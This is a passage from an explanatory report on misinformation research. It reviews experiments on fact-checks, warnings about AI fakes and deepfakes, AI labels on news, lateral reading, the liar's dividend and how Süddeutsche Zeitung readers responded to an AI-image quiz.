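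In Poland, both kinds of fact-check also reduced belief in false claims, by 0.29 and 0.21 points. But the fact-checks that emphasised the claim, which seemed to work best in the United States, also lowered Polish participants' belief in true claims by 0.16 points. News coverage of misinformation made Polish participants worse at telling true claims from false ones. None of the measures had a clear effect in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger.

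These measures made people doubt particular claims without much affecting whom they trusted. Hoes and colleagues asked about seven institutions, including journalists, scientists and the government, and most of the measures did not change trust in any of them in any country. Altay and colleagues found the opposite, which is another reason not to treat trust in sources and belief in claims as the same thing.

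### The cost of doubting true news

Because most people see far more true news than false news, the harm from losing a tenth of a point of belief in true claims can outweigh the benefit of losing a third of a point of belief in false ones.

The American results give a rough estimate of how common false claims must be for these measures to do more good than harm. The threshold would be 23% of the claims people see for fact-checks that emphasised who made the claim, and 47% for ordinary news coverage of misinformation. These figures assume that a measure affects every claim people see as it affected the claims in the experiment, and that wrongly doubting a true claim is as bad as wrongly believing a false one.

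Tulin and colleagues cite estimates that the vast majority of information in the average news diet is accurate. On these assumptions, the coverage would do more harm than good for most people. However, a false claim about a medicine can do much more damage than doubt about a true story on road repairs, and the balance would also change if people saw many more fakes.

The same reasoning applies to experiments in general. If half the headlines in an experiment are false, a measure that makes people suspicious of everything looks fairly harmless, because each justified doubt can offset an unjustified one. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* describes a more realistic test. The researchers compared feeds with 50%, 20% and 12.5% misinformation, filling the last with social posts that were neither true nor false.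 According to the paper's title, nudges can still work when misinformation is rare.

### Lessons about generative AI

Many current warnings are about AI systems that can write convincing articles and create realistic pictures. Tulin and colleagues tested such a warning on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. Some watched a two-minute video about how to use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. Its example was a fake story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Others watched a similar video about using the systems to make art, including a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes, and a control group watched no video.

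All participants then saw four genuine news items and four false ones made with AI, and said whether each event had really happened. People who had watched the disinformation video were more likely than the control group to say that an event had not happened. The odds of that answer were 1.16 times as high, which would raise its share from 50% to about 54%. The increase was similar for genuine and false items, and the video did not make people better at telling them apart.

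People were very bad at this to begin with. The average participant scored 0.15 on the d′ scale, barely better than guessing, compared with 1.05 for the invented reader in the first section. The video taught participants to worry about fakes but gave no tips on how to recognise them. Many wrote afterwards that they felt scared and did not know "what to believe anymore".

The evidence that the video increased general doubt is weaker than it first appears. The comparison counted each person's eight answers as separate observations, which can make a result look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues calculated one bias score per person, the groups did not clearly differ. People who watched the art video also answered "fake" slightly more often than those who watched no video, but this could be due to chance.

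Participants called 54% of the items fake when 50% were, which was reasonable suspicion for this set but would be much less reasonable on an ordinary news site. People who said they were already familiar with generative AI were less likely to call items fake, whichever video they had seen. Doubt may be strongest when people first learn about the technology, although those who had never heard of it could also differ in other ways.

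### Deepfakes and labels

In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in the United Kingdom one of three versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. Only one version revealed how the video had been made. People were more likely to be unsure about the video than to be fooled by it, and this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

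Being unsure was a reasonable response to a strange video. The experiment had no genuine video for comparison, so it couldn't show whether people would have become equally unsure about real footage. It also tested a single clip from 2018, when few people had seen a deepfake and the technology was much worse. But it gave an early reason to think fakes could do harm even if few people believed them. Politicians can exploit such uncertainty by calling genuine recordings fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

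Labels on AI-generated news are meant to prevent this uncertainty, but they can also lower trust. In Toff and Simon's (2023) *Or they could just not use it?*, 1,483 Americans read an AI-written article about the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders or the investigation into Hunter Biden. Some saw a label saying that the news organisation had used AI, and others saw the same article without it.

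The AI label lowered trust in the organisation from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. It made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the article was (an average of 2.06 without the label and 2.03 with it, on a four-point scale). Readers seem to have thought less of the organisation because it used AI, rather than because they found fault with the article.

The drop was largest among people who generally trusted the news, and there was none among those who did not trust it at all. This is consistent with cynicism, since cynics have already decided what to think of news organisations. But the least trusting people's ratings might also have stayed the same because they were already low and had little room to fall.

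Toff and Simon did not compare true and false articles, but they describe an experiment by Longoni and colleagues (2022) that compared true and false headlines. People were more likely to reject a headline by an AI than one by a human, whether it was true or false. With AI headlines, they therefore made more mistakes about true ones and fewer about false ones, which is the pattern expected from general scepticism.

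The AI label lowered trust much less when the article ended with a list of the reports it was based on. Most participants probably did not read those reports, but the list showed that the organisation was willing to let them check. More than 80% of participants wanted news organisations to disclose their use of AI, but an organisation that does so may lose some of their trust unless it also gives them a way to verify the story.

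### Measures that improve discernment

The most promising measures give people specific information. *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver, 2024) reports that fact-checks and other corrections have reduced misperceptions about subjects such as climate change and public health, whether people saw them before or after the false claim. Such a correction gives people a reason to doubt one claim but no particular reason to doubt others, though the Polish results show that doubt can still spread.

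In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI systems that give wrong answers. They reviewed experiments on how people use AI for tasks such as choosing products and making medical decisions. A general warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, measures that drew attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not clearly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

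In experiments on three kinds of task, telling people where an AI system tends to fail helped them notice its errors and rely on it more appropriately. When the AI cited sources, people also tended to be less likely to accept its wrong answers, presumably because checking was easier. Explanations alone made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong.

General lessons in media literacy have more mixed effects. Guess and colleagues (2020) tested tips for spotting false news modelled on a Facebook campaign. The tips reduced belief in both mainstream and false headlines, but reduced belief in false ones more. Discernment, the ability to tell the two apart, rose by 26.5% in a national sample of Americans and by 17.5% among highly educated people in India.

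Some other lessons may do little more than make people suspicious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis, cites evidence that games designed to "inoculate" people against misinformation may reduce belief in false news by making players doubt true news as well. It recommends that researchers always report the effects on true news and check whether an apparent gain in discernment comes from a greater tendency to answer "false".

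Another approach is to help people recognise reliable news. Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) found that tips promoting reliable news improved discernment and raised trust in traditional media. This could help because, in the meta-analysis, people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. They may gain more from learning to accept true stories than from further practice at rejecting false ones.

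That advantage depends on which headlines researchers choose. Most experiments in the meta-analysis took their false headlines from fact-checking websites, which may pick claims that are easy to recognise as false. In three papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them. The 10,170 Americans in those experiments were less discerning than average and more likely to believe false headlines than to doubt true ones. Tips that encourage trust could do harm under those conditions.

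### How long the effects last

When Hoes and colleagues questioned their American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. The fact-checks no longer reduced belief in false claims, and people no longer doubted true ones. A single warning is therefore unlikely to make people lastingly cynical.

The gains from Guess and colleagues' tips were still measurable several weeks later in the United States, but not in India. The effects of conversations in which an AI argued against people's conspiracy theories lasted longer and had not measurably faded after two months. One reason may be that these conversations dealt with the evidence for a belief people already held, while general tips help only if people remember to use them.

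None of these experiments exposed people to warnings week after week, as the news does. Tulin and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings may explain why even their control group leaned slightly towards calling news fake. If the effect of each warning fades before the next one arrives, doubt should stay near its original level. But more frequent warnings could keep doubt permanently higher, even if the effect of each one is temporary.

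### Becoming more partisan or giving up

People who doubt the news might fall back on their partisan opinions, as Ladd found among those who distrust the press, or they might stop caring, as Ovadya predicted.

The meta-analysis gives some support to the view that doubt is partisan. Across 31 samples, participants were about equally good at telling true news from false whether or not it suited their politics, but they were much more doubtful of unwelcome news, by 0.78 standard deviations. When news suited their side, they were no more inclined to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. People who say they doubt the news may therefore mean only news that doesn't suit their side.

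But these experiments did not test whether making people more doubtful changes their partisanship. In the experiments by Dawson and colleagues, people who learned of a health agency's error trusted the agency less but did not trust any partisan source more.

Hoes and colleagues' data suggest a link between general scepticism and political disengagement. In the United States, people with less interest in politics believed fewer true claims and fewer false ones. This general scepticism appeared among the people least likely to care which party a claim helped. In Poland, less interested people also believed fewer true claims but slightly more false ones, so they were simply worse at telling the two apart.

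These are correlations, so people may lose interest in politics because they doubt what they hear, or they may doubt it because they have never paid attention. Older Americans also believed fewer claims of both kinds, yet they vote more than younger people, so general doubt evidently doesn't always lead people to withdraw from politics.

News avoidance is similarly hard to interpret, because people may find the news upsetting or boring without thinking it is all lies. Cynics may also keep reading, and one who enjoys catching journalists in mistakes could follow the news more closely than someone who trusts it.

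People who avoid traditional news may still look for information elsewhere. Rasul et al. (2025), in *It's all fake news*, suggest that people who think the news media spread falsehoods may turn to other channels, including AI systems that they expect to summarise the news without bias. Rasul et al. also expect partisans to be more likely to switch. Unlike a thorough cynic, a reader who switches for this reason still thinks that some source can be trusted.

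Less trust can lead people to read more of a good newspaper, as it did in an experiment with readers of the German daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

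## When people check more or turn to reliable outlets

The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s readers turned to a newspaper they already trusted instead of investigating suspicious stories themselves. Surveys suggest that many people would also turn to an outlet they trust, while others say they would check official sources or search online. These reactions are evidence against the tribal hypothesis only if people actually respond this way and end up better informed.

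### What people say they would do

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 Digital News Report, 58% of respondents worried about telling true from false in online news. The latest figure is 62%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

In 2025, 38% of respondents said they would check doubtful news with a source they trust. Official sources and search engines were the next most common answers. Fact-checking websites came fourth, at 25%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Press Gazette (2025) reports 14% for social media and 9% for AI chatbots.

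The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* compares the outlets that some respondents named in four countries. In Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom, they mostly named public broadcasters and upmarket newspapers. *Ekstra Bladet*, *Bild* and *MailOnline* did not make the lists despite their huge audiences, so people seem to distinguish between what they like to read and what they would rely on. The American list included Fox News, which many people in the centre and on the left distrust, so the tribal hypothesis fits the United States better than the other three countries.

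People on the political right were less likely to name fact-checkers, official sources or Wikipedia, but they did not strongly prefer another source instead. The 20% of respondents who could not say where they stood politically gave the most unusual answers. Of these, 29% did not know how they would check a claim, compared with 13% of all respondents. They were much less likely to name any of the popular sources, but they named people they knew, social media and other users' comments nearly as often as everyone else did. People who rely on acquaintances in this way may therefore have no political allegiance.

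### What people do when researchers watch

Respondents may exaggerate how often they check information. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, recorded what people did. In two experiments, 5,387 British adults each saw one Facebook-style post about climate change, Covid-19 or nutrition and judged whether its claims were scientifically valid. They had no time limit and could look at other websites.

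Half of the participants who received no help or extra payment finished within 33 seconds. Among those who said they had searched elsewhere and looked beyond the first results, about one in five had never left the page.

Some participants saw a pop-up with tips on checking, and others could double their fee by answering correctly. The table shows the results of the second experiment, in which most participants did not know the outlets.

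| Group | Median time spent on the post | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No help or bonus | 33 seconds | 64.6% |
| Tips | 34 seconds | 66.2% |
| Bonus | 48 seconds | 71.2% |
| Tips and bonus | 58 seconds | 72.9% |

The tips made people more likely to say they had used the recommended techniques, but the small rise in correct answers could be due to chance. The bonus had a clearer effect, so people can apparently judge claims better than they normally do but often don't think it's worth the effort.

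Participants checked least when they trusted the outlet. In the first experiment, 20% of the people who saw the tips used the techniques on posts from unknown sources, but only 6.7% did so on posts from trusted ones. This saves time if the trust is justified. Two of the posts, one from the BBC and one from the *Daily Mail*, covered the same valid scientific article in similar words. Participants judged the BBC post correctly 91% of the time and the *Daily Mail* post 77% of the time. Those who distrusted the *Daily Mail* were more likely to reject its accurate post.

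### When searching online makes things worse

Many guides to spotting misinformation tell people to search online. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021. They chose popular articles from mainstream and low-quality American sites, usually within three days of publication, and had six professional fact-checkers rate them. Participants rated the same articles with or without instructions to search for more information.

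In experiments 1 and 5, the researchers compared people who received the instructions with people who didn't. In the other three, the same people rated an article before and after searching. The table shows how much more often people called articles true after receiving the instructions or searching. The last column subtracts the change for false articles from the change for true ones.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles | Change in discernment |
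|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | +5.7 points | +7.2 points | +1.5 points |
| 2. New articles | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. The same articles, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Articles about Covid-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. New articles, with Google searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 | About +4 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment. In the first four, it raised the share of people who believed them by about a fifth. In experiment 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

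But searching also tended to increase belief in true articles, although the increases in experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance. It mostly made people more likely to believe what they had read, and did not consistently change how well they told true articles from false ones. Warnings, by contrast, can cause general scepticism. The effect on true articles was largest when they came from low-quality sites, probably because participants found the same story elsewhere. Most people already believed the mainstream articles.

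Whether searching for news stories online does more harm than good depends on which stories people look up. Someone who looks up every story will mostly look up true ones, but someone who looks up only suspicious stories will see a larger share of false ones, and each search could make a false story more convincing.

### Why searchers found bad information

Reliable outlets rarely repeat an invented story, and fact-checkers may take weeks to check it, if they ever do. Until then, a search for it may mostly return other unreliable sites that copied it. Researchers call this shortage of reliable results a data void.

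In experiment 5, a browser extension recorded participants' Google results. At least one unreliable news site appeared in the results for 38% of people searching about false articles and 15% of those searching about true ones.

The results depended heavily on how people worded their searches. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline. One false article had a headline about an "engineered famine" caused by Covid-19 policies. Of the searches that included both words, 63% returned unreliable results, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did.

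The increase in false beliefs occurred mainly among people who got low-quality results. Those who saw only very reliable sites were neither more likely nor detectably less likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched, so even good results did not help much. These comparisons can't establish cause, because people got different results partly by searching in different ways.

Politics seems to have played a small part. People whose views matched a false article were slightly more likely to get unreliable results, but this could be due to chance. The effect of low-quality results on belief also did not clearly differ when the article suited the reader's politics. Most of these people were misled while trying to check something, which is different from believing whatever their own side believes.

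The professional fact-checkers often disagreed about the articles. When Aslett and colleagues re-examined four experiments using only the articles with clearer verdicts, searching still increased belief in false ones, but in two of the experiments the effect could then have been due to chance.

In the study *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos, rated them, searched online and rated them again. Searching lowered their average rating of the content's credibility from 2.2 to 1.9. Aslett and colleagues' fourth experiment, also about Covid-19, found the opposite. That casts doubt on one possible explanation for the YouTube result, that people found better information because many reliable sites had already written about the videos' claims.

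### Looking up the source

Professional fact-checkers usually leave an unfamiliar website quickly to see what others say about it, a habit known as lateral reading. They also look through the search results before clicking on one. Researchers at Stanford found that historians and university students, who did this less, were much easier to fool.

The International Life Sciences Institute describes itself online as a non-profit organisation that uses science to improve health. Its website looks professional and has an address ending in ".org", which anybody can buy. Readers who search for the institute's name will learn within seconds that large food companies fund it.

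Searching for the organisation behind a claim can turn up people with no interest in defending it, whereas pasting in a headline or the claim's exact words mostly turns up people who repeat the claim. Searching for the organisation works less well if nobody reliable has written about it.

Sam Wineburg and colleagues gave about half of roughly 500 American high school students six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading. The others had their usual lessons. According to *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, the researchers' summary, the students who were taught lateral reading became significantly better at judging credibility. Andrews (2022) reports in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that they doubled their scores but still earned only half of the possible points.

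A shorter course had no clear lasting effect in Sweden. Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, followed 459 students, some of whom had practised fact-checking for a single lesson. Three months later, those who had practised were not significantly better at judging news and did not report using checking tools more often. The school helped assign classes to the different lessons, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, both trials suggest that careful checking takes practice.

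Students who thought it important to have credible information were better at recognising accurate news. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking doubted true and false news alike and were no better at telling them apart. Students' confidence in their own ability did not predict success either.

Careful checking also requires people to accept unwelcome results. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that both liberals and conservatives trusted true headlines more and false ones less after an AI system had checked them correctly. But in one experiment, trust in false headlines still fell, but by less, when the headlines suited people's politics.

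### When checking is worth the effort

The Forethought commenter quoted at the start of the report thought people become tribal partly because finding the truth gets harder and less rewarding. But worse sources can also make checking more worthwhile, as an example with invented numbers shows.

A reader normally believes what a newspaper reports but could spend time checking it elsewhere. If being right about a story is worth an hour of the reader's time, raising the chance of being right by 30 percentage points is worth 18 minutes.

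| How often the newspaper is right | How often a check gives the right answer | Reader's chance of being right after checking | Longest check worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 95% | None |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 60% | 70% | 70% | 6 minutes |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | None |

At first, checking the newspaper is pointless, because the newspaper is more likely to be right even when the check contradicts it. A ten-minute check becomes worthwhile if the newspaper alone gets less reliable, but it soon stops being worthwhile if the sources people use for checking do too.

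So the commenter's argument applies when the tools for checking get worse along with everything else. Fake stories may encourage people to check, but fake fact-checks and copied articles in the search results discourage them. Even then, a reader who gives up checking doesn't have to adopt their group's opinion. They can stay 60% sure or ignore the subject.

*Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens* argues that deciding what not to read is a skill, because attention is limited and low-quality sites compete for it by provoking outrage and curiosity. It recommends removing temptations from one's devices and using lateral reading to decide whether a site deserves any attention. In *The attention economy has never been more cutthroat* (2023), Hertwig, Kozyreva and colleagues make the same case to a general audience. Someone who follows this advice might look apathetic in a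 survey of news habits, even though they are saving their effort for questions where it can help.

Paying people for accuracy helps only if they have some way of finding the right answer. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, 350 Americans judged 20 short summaries of research findings, half of which had been altered to make them false. Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, but this did not overcome their partisan beliefs. The researchers had deliberately chosen findings that most people would not know. The participants may have answered out of loyalty to their side, or they may have had only their political assumptions to go on.

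### The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment

Readers can avoid much of the work of checking by choosing an outlet that checks for them. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested whether people do this when they realise how convincing fakes have become.

The researchers worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper emailed its subscribers and showed a pop-up to 1% of its website's visitors, inviting them to take a quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers.

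A computer randomly gave each person one of two quizzes. The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real and one made with AI, and tried to identify the AI picture. The control group saw only real pictures and said which country each was taken in. Both quizzes took about four minutes.

The treatment group got 28% of the answers right, barely more than the 25% they would have got by guessing among the four options. The control group got 88% right.

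The AI quiz raised people's concern about disinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, or about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6. The rise was small in points partly because people were already very worried, with an average of about 5.6.

Trust fell slightly for every outlet, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The table uses a scale from 0 to 3.

| Outlet | Average trust in the control group | Effect of the AI quiz | Effect as a share of the average |
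|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF, the public broadcasters | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
| *Bild*, a tabloid | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

The outlets people trusted most therefore lost the smallest share of that trust. The percentages are only a rough guide, because a small change produces a large percentage when the average is close to zero.

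Campante and colleagues reported a fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations in their 2025 abstract and 0.05 in their July 2026 slides. The figures are compatible because trust in each outlet fell by about 0.05, while an index combining all six outlets fell by about 0.09.

### What the readers did next

The researchers could track about 6,000 participants on the newspaper's website. Over the next three days, the treatment group made 2.5% more visits than expected from the control group's behavior, or about one extra visit for every three readers. The effect then shrank, and after the fifth day it could have been due to chance.

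The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months after the quiz, the share of people who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the treatment group. That meant about a third fewer cancellations, because very few subscribers cancel in any five-month period. The increase is given as 1.1% in the 2025 abstract, which is nearly the same because almost everyone kept their subscription.

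People who took the AI quiz did not say they would pay more for the newspaper. A survey of intentions would therefore have missed the effect, and a survey of trust would have suggested that the paper was doing worse.

The extra visits were not to articles about AI, and people did not read more about sport. Failing a quiz does not in itself seem to explain the extra visits, because people in the control group who found their own quiz hard behaved no differently from those who found it easy.

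The newspaper has an interest in the result, since Campante and colleagues estimate that the retained subscribers are worth €456,000 a year to it. One of the researchers, Felix Hagemeister, also works there. However, random assignment and the use of the website's own records make the main findings harder to attribute to wishful thinking.

### How a newspaper can gain readers while losing trust

Campante told Nieman Lab that if trustworthiness becomes scarce, it should become more valuable, as quoted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*.

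The researchers' model treats each outlet's reports as the truth plus random error. The variance of this error is the outlet's noise, and people prefer outlets with less noise. AI fakes add the same amount of noise, Δ, to every outlet, but a trustworthy outlet can filter some of it out, so its noise rises by only α × Δ, where α is between 0 and 1.

The effect on demand depends on α. In a simplified version with invented numbers, readers weight each of two outlets in proportion to 1 ÷ its variance, which is the most accurate way to combine independent reports. Fakes add a variance of 4.

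| Case | Variance of good outlet | Variance of poor outlet | Weight on good outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Neither outlet filters out fakes | 5 | 8 | 62% |
| Good outlet filters out 90% of the added noise (α = 0.1) | 1.4 | 8 | 85% |

If neither outlet can keep out the fakes, the good one loses much of its advantage. If the good outlet can filter out most of them, people rely on it more, even though its reports are less accurate than before. In this example, people rely on it more when it filters out more than three quarters of the added noise.

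This helps to explain how worse information could lead people either to tribalism or to better sources. When the formula from Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's model is applied to failing sources, people turn to their own side if all sources lose accuracy but keep their slant. They turn to a reliable outlet if it keeps most of its accuracy while the others lose theirs. The quiz changed only what readers believed about fakes, so the experiment shows how they respond when they think information has become worse. It doesn't show whether newspapers can keep fakes out.

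### Loyalty or reliability

Nearly all the participants already paid for the newspaper, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who trust no outlet. The increase in visits came from heavy readers. The quarter who visited most often made about 0.26 more visits a day, on top of their usual 11.5. The quarter who visited least became just as concerned but showed no detectable increase. However, they visited only about once every three days, so they may also have increased their visits by about 2%, which would have been too small to detect.

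Concern may not have lasted. In February 2026, a follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no measurable effect on concern or on trust in any outlet.

The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* leans centre-left, and many of its readers presumably do too. They may have turned to it because it is accurate or because they agree with its politics. The experiment did not measure readers' politics, and Campante and colleagues plan to study partisanship next.

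Two findings are weak evidence against party loyalty as an explanation. Trust in the newspaper fell by about as much as trust in the public broadcasters. The effect on visits was also larger among people who usually read little about politics than among those who read a lot, but this difference could be due to chance, and people who read little about politics may still be loyal to a party.

A better test would separate accuracy from politics. For example, researchers could give the same quiz to readers of a conservative newspaper with a poor record, then show them how often that paper and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had been right. Readers who want accuracy should move towards the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, while those who rely on their group should keep their paper or move to another conservative outlet. Researchers could also test whether centre-left readers still believe the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*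 when it exposes a politician they voted for.

The same team has run a larger trial with about 150,000 subscribers. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), a third received an article and quiz on spotting fake videos, a third received an ordinary article, and a third received no email. Comparing the groups could show whether a newspaper benefits from teaching readers to recognise fakes or merely from emailing them. The registry lists the trial as completed in October 2025, but neither the registry nor the July 2026 slides report results.

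### News use during the pandemic

Evidence from the early months of Covid-19 covers a much wider group of people. False claims about the virus were common then, reliable information was incomplete, and mistakes could be dangerous.

In *Quantifying the "infodemic"*, Altay, Nielsen and Fletcher (2022) analysed an estimated 905 billion visits to news sites in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany between 2017 and 2021. People read more online news in 2020, and trustworthy outlets gained the most visits. The study by Altay and colleagues on the effect of seeing more false headlines was by a different group.

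Television news viewing boomed during the pandemic even though trust in the media fell, according to Press Gazette's *Covid-19 has prompted boom for TV news* (2020). This resembles the result of the German experiment, although here the people who watched more news may not have been the ones who lost trust.

The figures show that people can face a large amount of unreliable information in a frightening situation without abandoning reliable news. They do not establish that unreliable information drove people to better outlets, because the pandemic gave even those who never worried about fakes a strong reason to follow the news. Many needed information that unreliable sites could not provide, such as whether schools were open. Rasul et al. point out that some sceptics do turn to alternative outlets.

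Facebook was less favourable to reliable news. Altay and colleagues report that untrustworthy outlets received 2.3% of web visits but 14.0% of the likes, shares and other reactions to news outlets on Facebook. In the United Kingdom, trustworthy outlets gained most on Facebook too, but in the other three countries both kinds of outlet gained. People may react to a post without believing it, and a small number of very active users can produce many reactions. Facebook also chooses much of what its users see, whereas someone who types in a newspaper's address has chosen the source themselves.

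## What AI-generated content and AI answers change

In most experiments so far, humans wrote the false stories, and readers who wanted to know more had to choose a website, a newspaper or a friend to ask. AI systems can now produce convincing fakes for almost nothing, answer readers' questions directly and argue with them at length. No experiment has followed people through these changes for years, so any claim about which of the five responses the changes encourage is partly inferred from earlier findings.

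### Calling real evidence fake

Suppose hidden microphones catch 50 politicians making a vile remark, and forgers produce two convincing recordings of innocent politicians doing the same (the numbers are invented). A voter who hears one of the 52 recordings can be 96% sure it is genuine. If cheap AI tools raise the number of forgeries to 50, the voter can be only 50% sure. Guilty and innocent politicians will both call the recordings fake, so a denial is no evidence either way. But with this many forgeries, voters have good reason to take a denial seriously, and guilty politicians benefit from forgeries they had nothing to do with.

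The liar's dividend is the benefit that liars get from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. The term comes from a 2019 article by Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. Politicians used this tactic before AI forgeries were common. In 2017, the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of him insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were real.

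Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the tactic in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or claimed the story was misinformation.

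The claim had two versions. One exploited uncertainty about what is real, and drew on remarks like one by Syria's President Bashar al-Assad, who dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". The other turned attention to the politician's opponents. The table shows how much each version raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with staying silent.

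| Version of the claim | Scandal in writing | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| Anything could be fake | 0.17 | No clear effect in either experiment |
| My opponents are behind it | 0.21 | No clear effect in February 2021, 0.14 in November 2022 |

In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal but saw no response from the politician said they would not support that politician. After either version of the claim, this fell to about a third.

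The video was much harder to deny. The one exception came just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high and more people had heard of deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues could not tell whether either factor explained it. All five experiments took place before convincing AI video became cheap to make, so politicians may now find it easier to dismiss real footage.

### Who accepted the denials

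When a politician made such a denial and blamed opponents, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the other party. Party made some difference, but group loyalty cannot explain the rise in the other party, because it should lead those people to reject the denial. General trust in the media did not fall compared with when the politician stayed silent.

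The experiments also leave some doubt about whether these denials work because people know that fakes exist. One experiment compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and a plain denial. The claim won more support than the apology, by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead over the plain denial could be due to chance, so politicians who falsely denied scandals fifty years ago may have gained just as much.

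It is also unclear how many people believed the denials. In the last experiment, 44% of those who saw no response from the politician thought he or she had made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who read a claim of misinformation. The other experiments asked vaguer questions and found no clear difference in belief between these two groups. In one experiment, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim removed the gain in support, although that gain was already small.

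### Suspicion of human work

Fakes that are easy to make can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to tell whether self-descriptions were written by a person or by AI. They were right 50% to 52% of the time. If they were equally accurate with both kinds of text, they mistook about 49 of every 100 human-written descriptions for AI writing. Another study found that training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use AI for their own writing every day do much better.

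Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026. In 4.4% of them, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, though this figure comes from only 37 reviews. The next highest share was 5.7%, for gardening books.

Some reviewers had checked, and several independently gave specific evidence against the same book, for example that it was "filled with GPT responses" or that its author did not exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Dibia measured suspicion and did not establish who wrote the books, so the study can't show how often the reviewers were wrong.

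Readers who wrongly suspect an author of using AI will presumably trust the author less and like the work less. Dibia cites 13 experiments in which people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI, and another in which people liked identical paintings less when they thought a machine had made them. This suspicion resembles general scepticism because it falls on honest and dishonest work alike. By contrast, a reader who looks up whether the author exists is checking carefully.

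### Inventing an author

Readers who cannot judge a text may look at who wrote it instead, but AI also makes it easier to invent authors. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, describe the book *Hypnocracy*, which appeared under the name of Jianwei Xun, a person who did not exist. The Italian author Andrea Colamedici had combined his own writing with passages by ChatGPT and Claude, and experienced critics did not notice the AI's part in the book.

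Colamedici meant this as a philosophical experiment and later revealed it. A propagandist could invent a professor or a reporter in the same way and never reveal it. A fake expert who published every week used to need a real person to write the articles. Now AI can write them, so a long list of publications is weaker evidence that an expert is real.

Readers who realise this will probably rely more on signs that are harder to forge, such as an institution's long public record or personal acquaintance with the source. Relying on a public record would favour established newspapers, as happened with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quiz. A neighbour is hard to fake, but may know nothing about vaccines or foreign wars. Easily made fakes could therefore push people towards reliable outlets if they already trust one that can keep fakes out, and towards their own circle if they don't.

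### Chatbots as news sources

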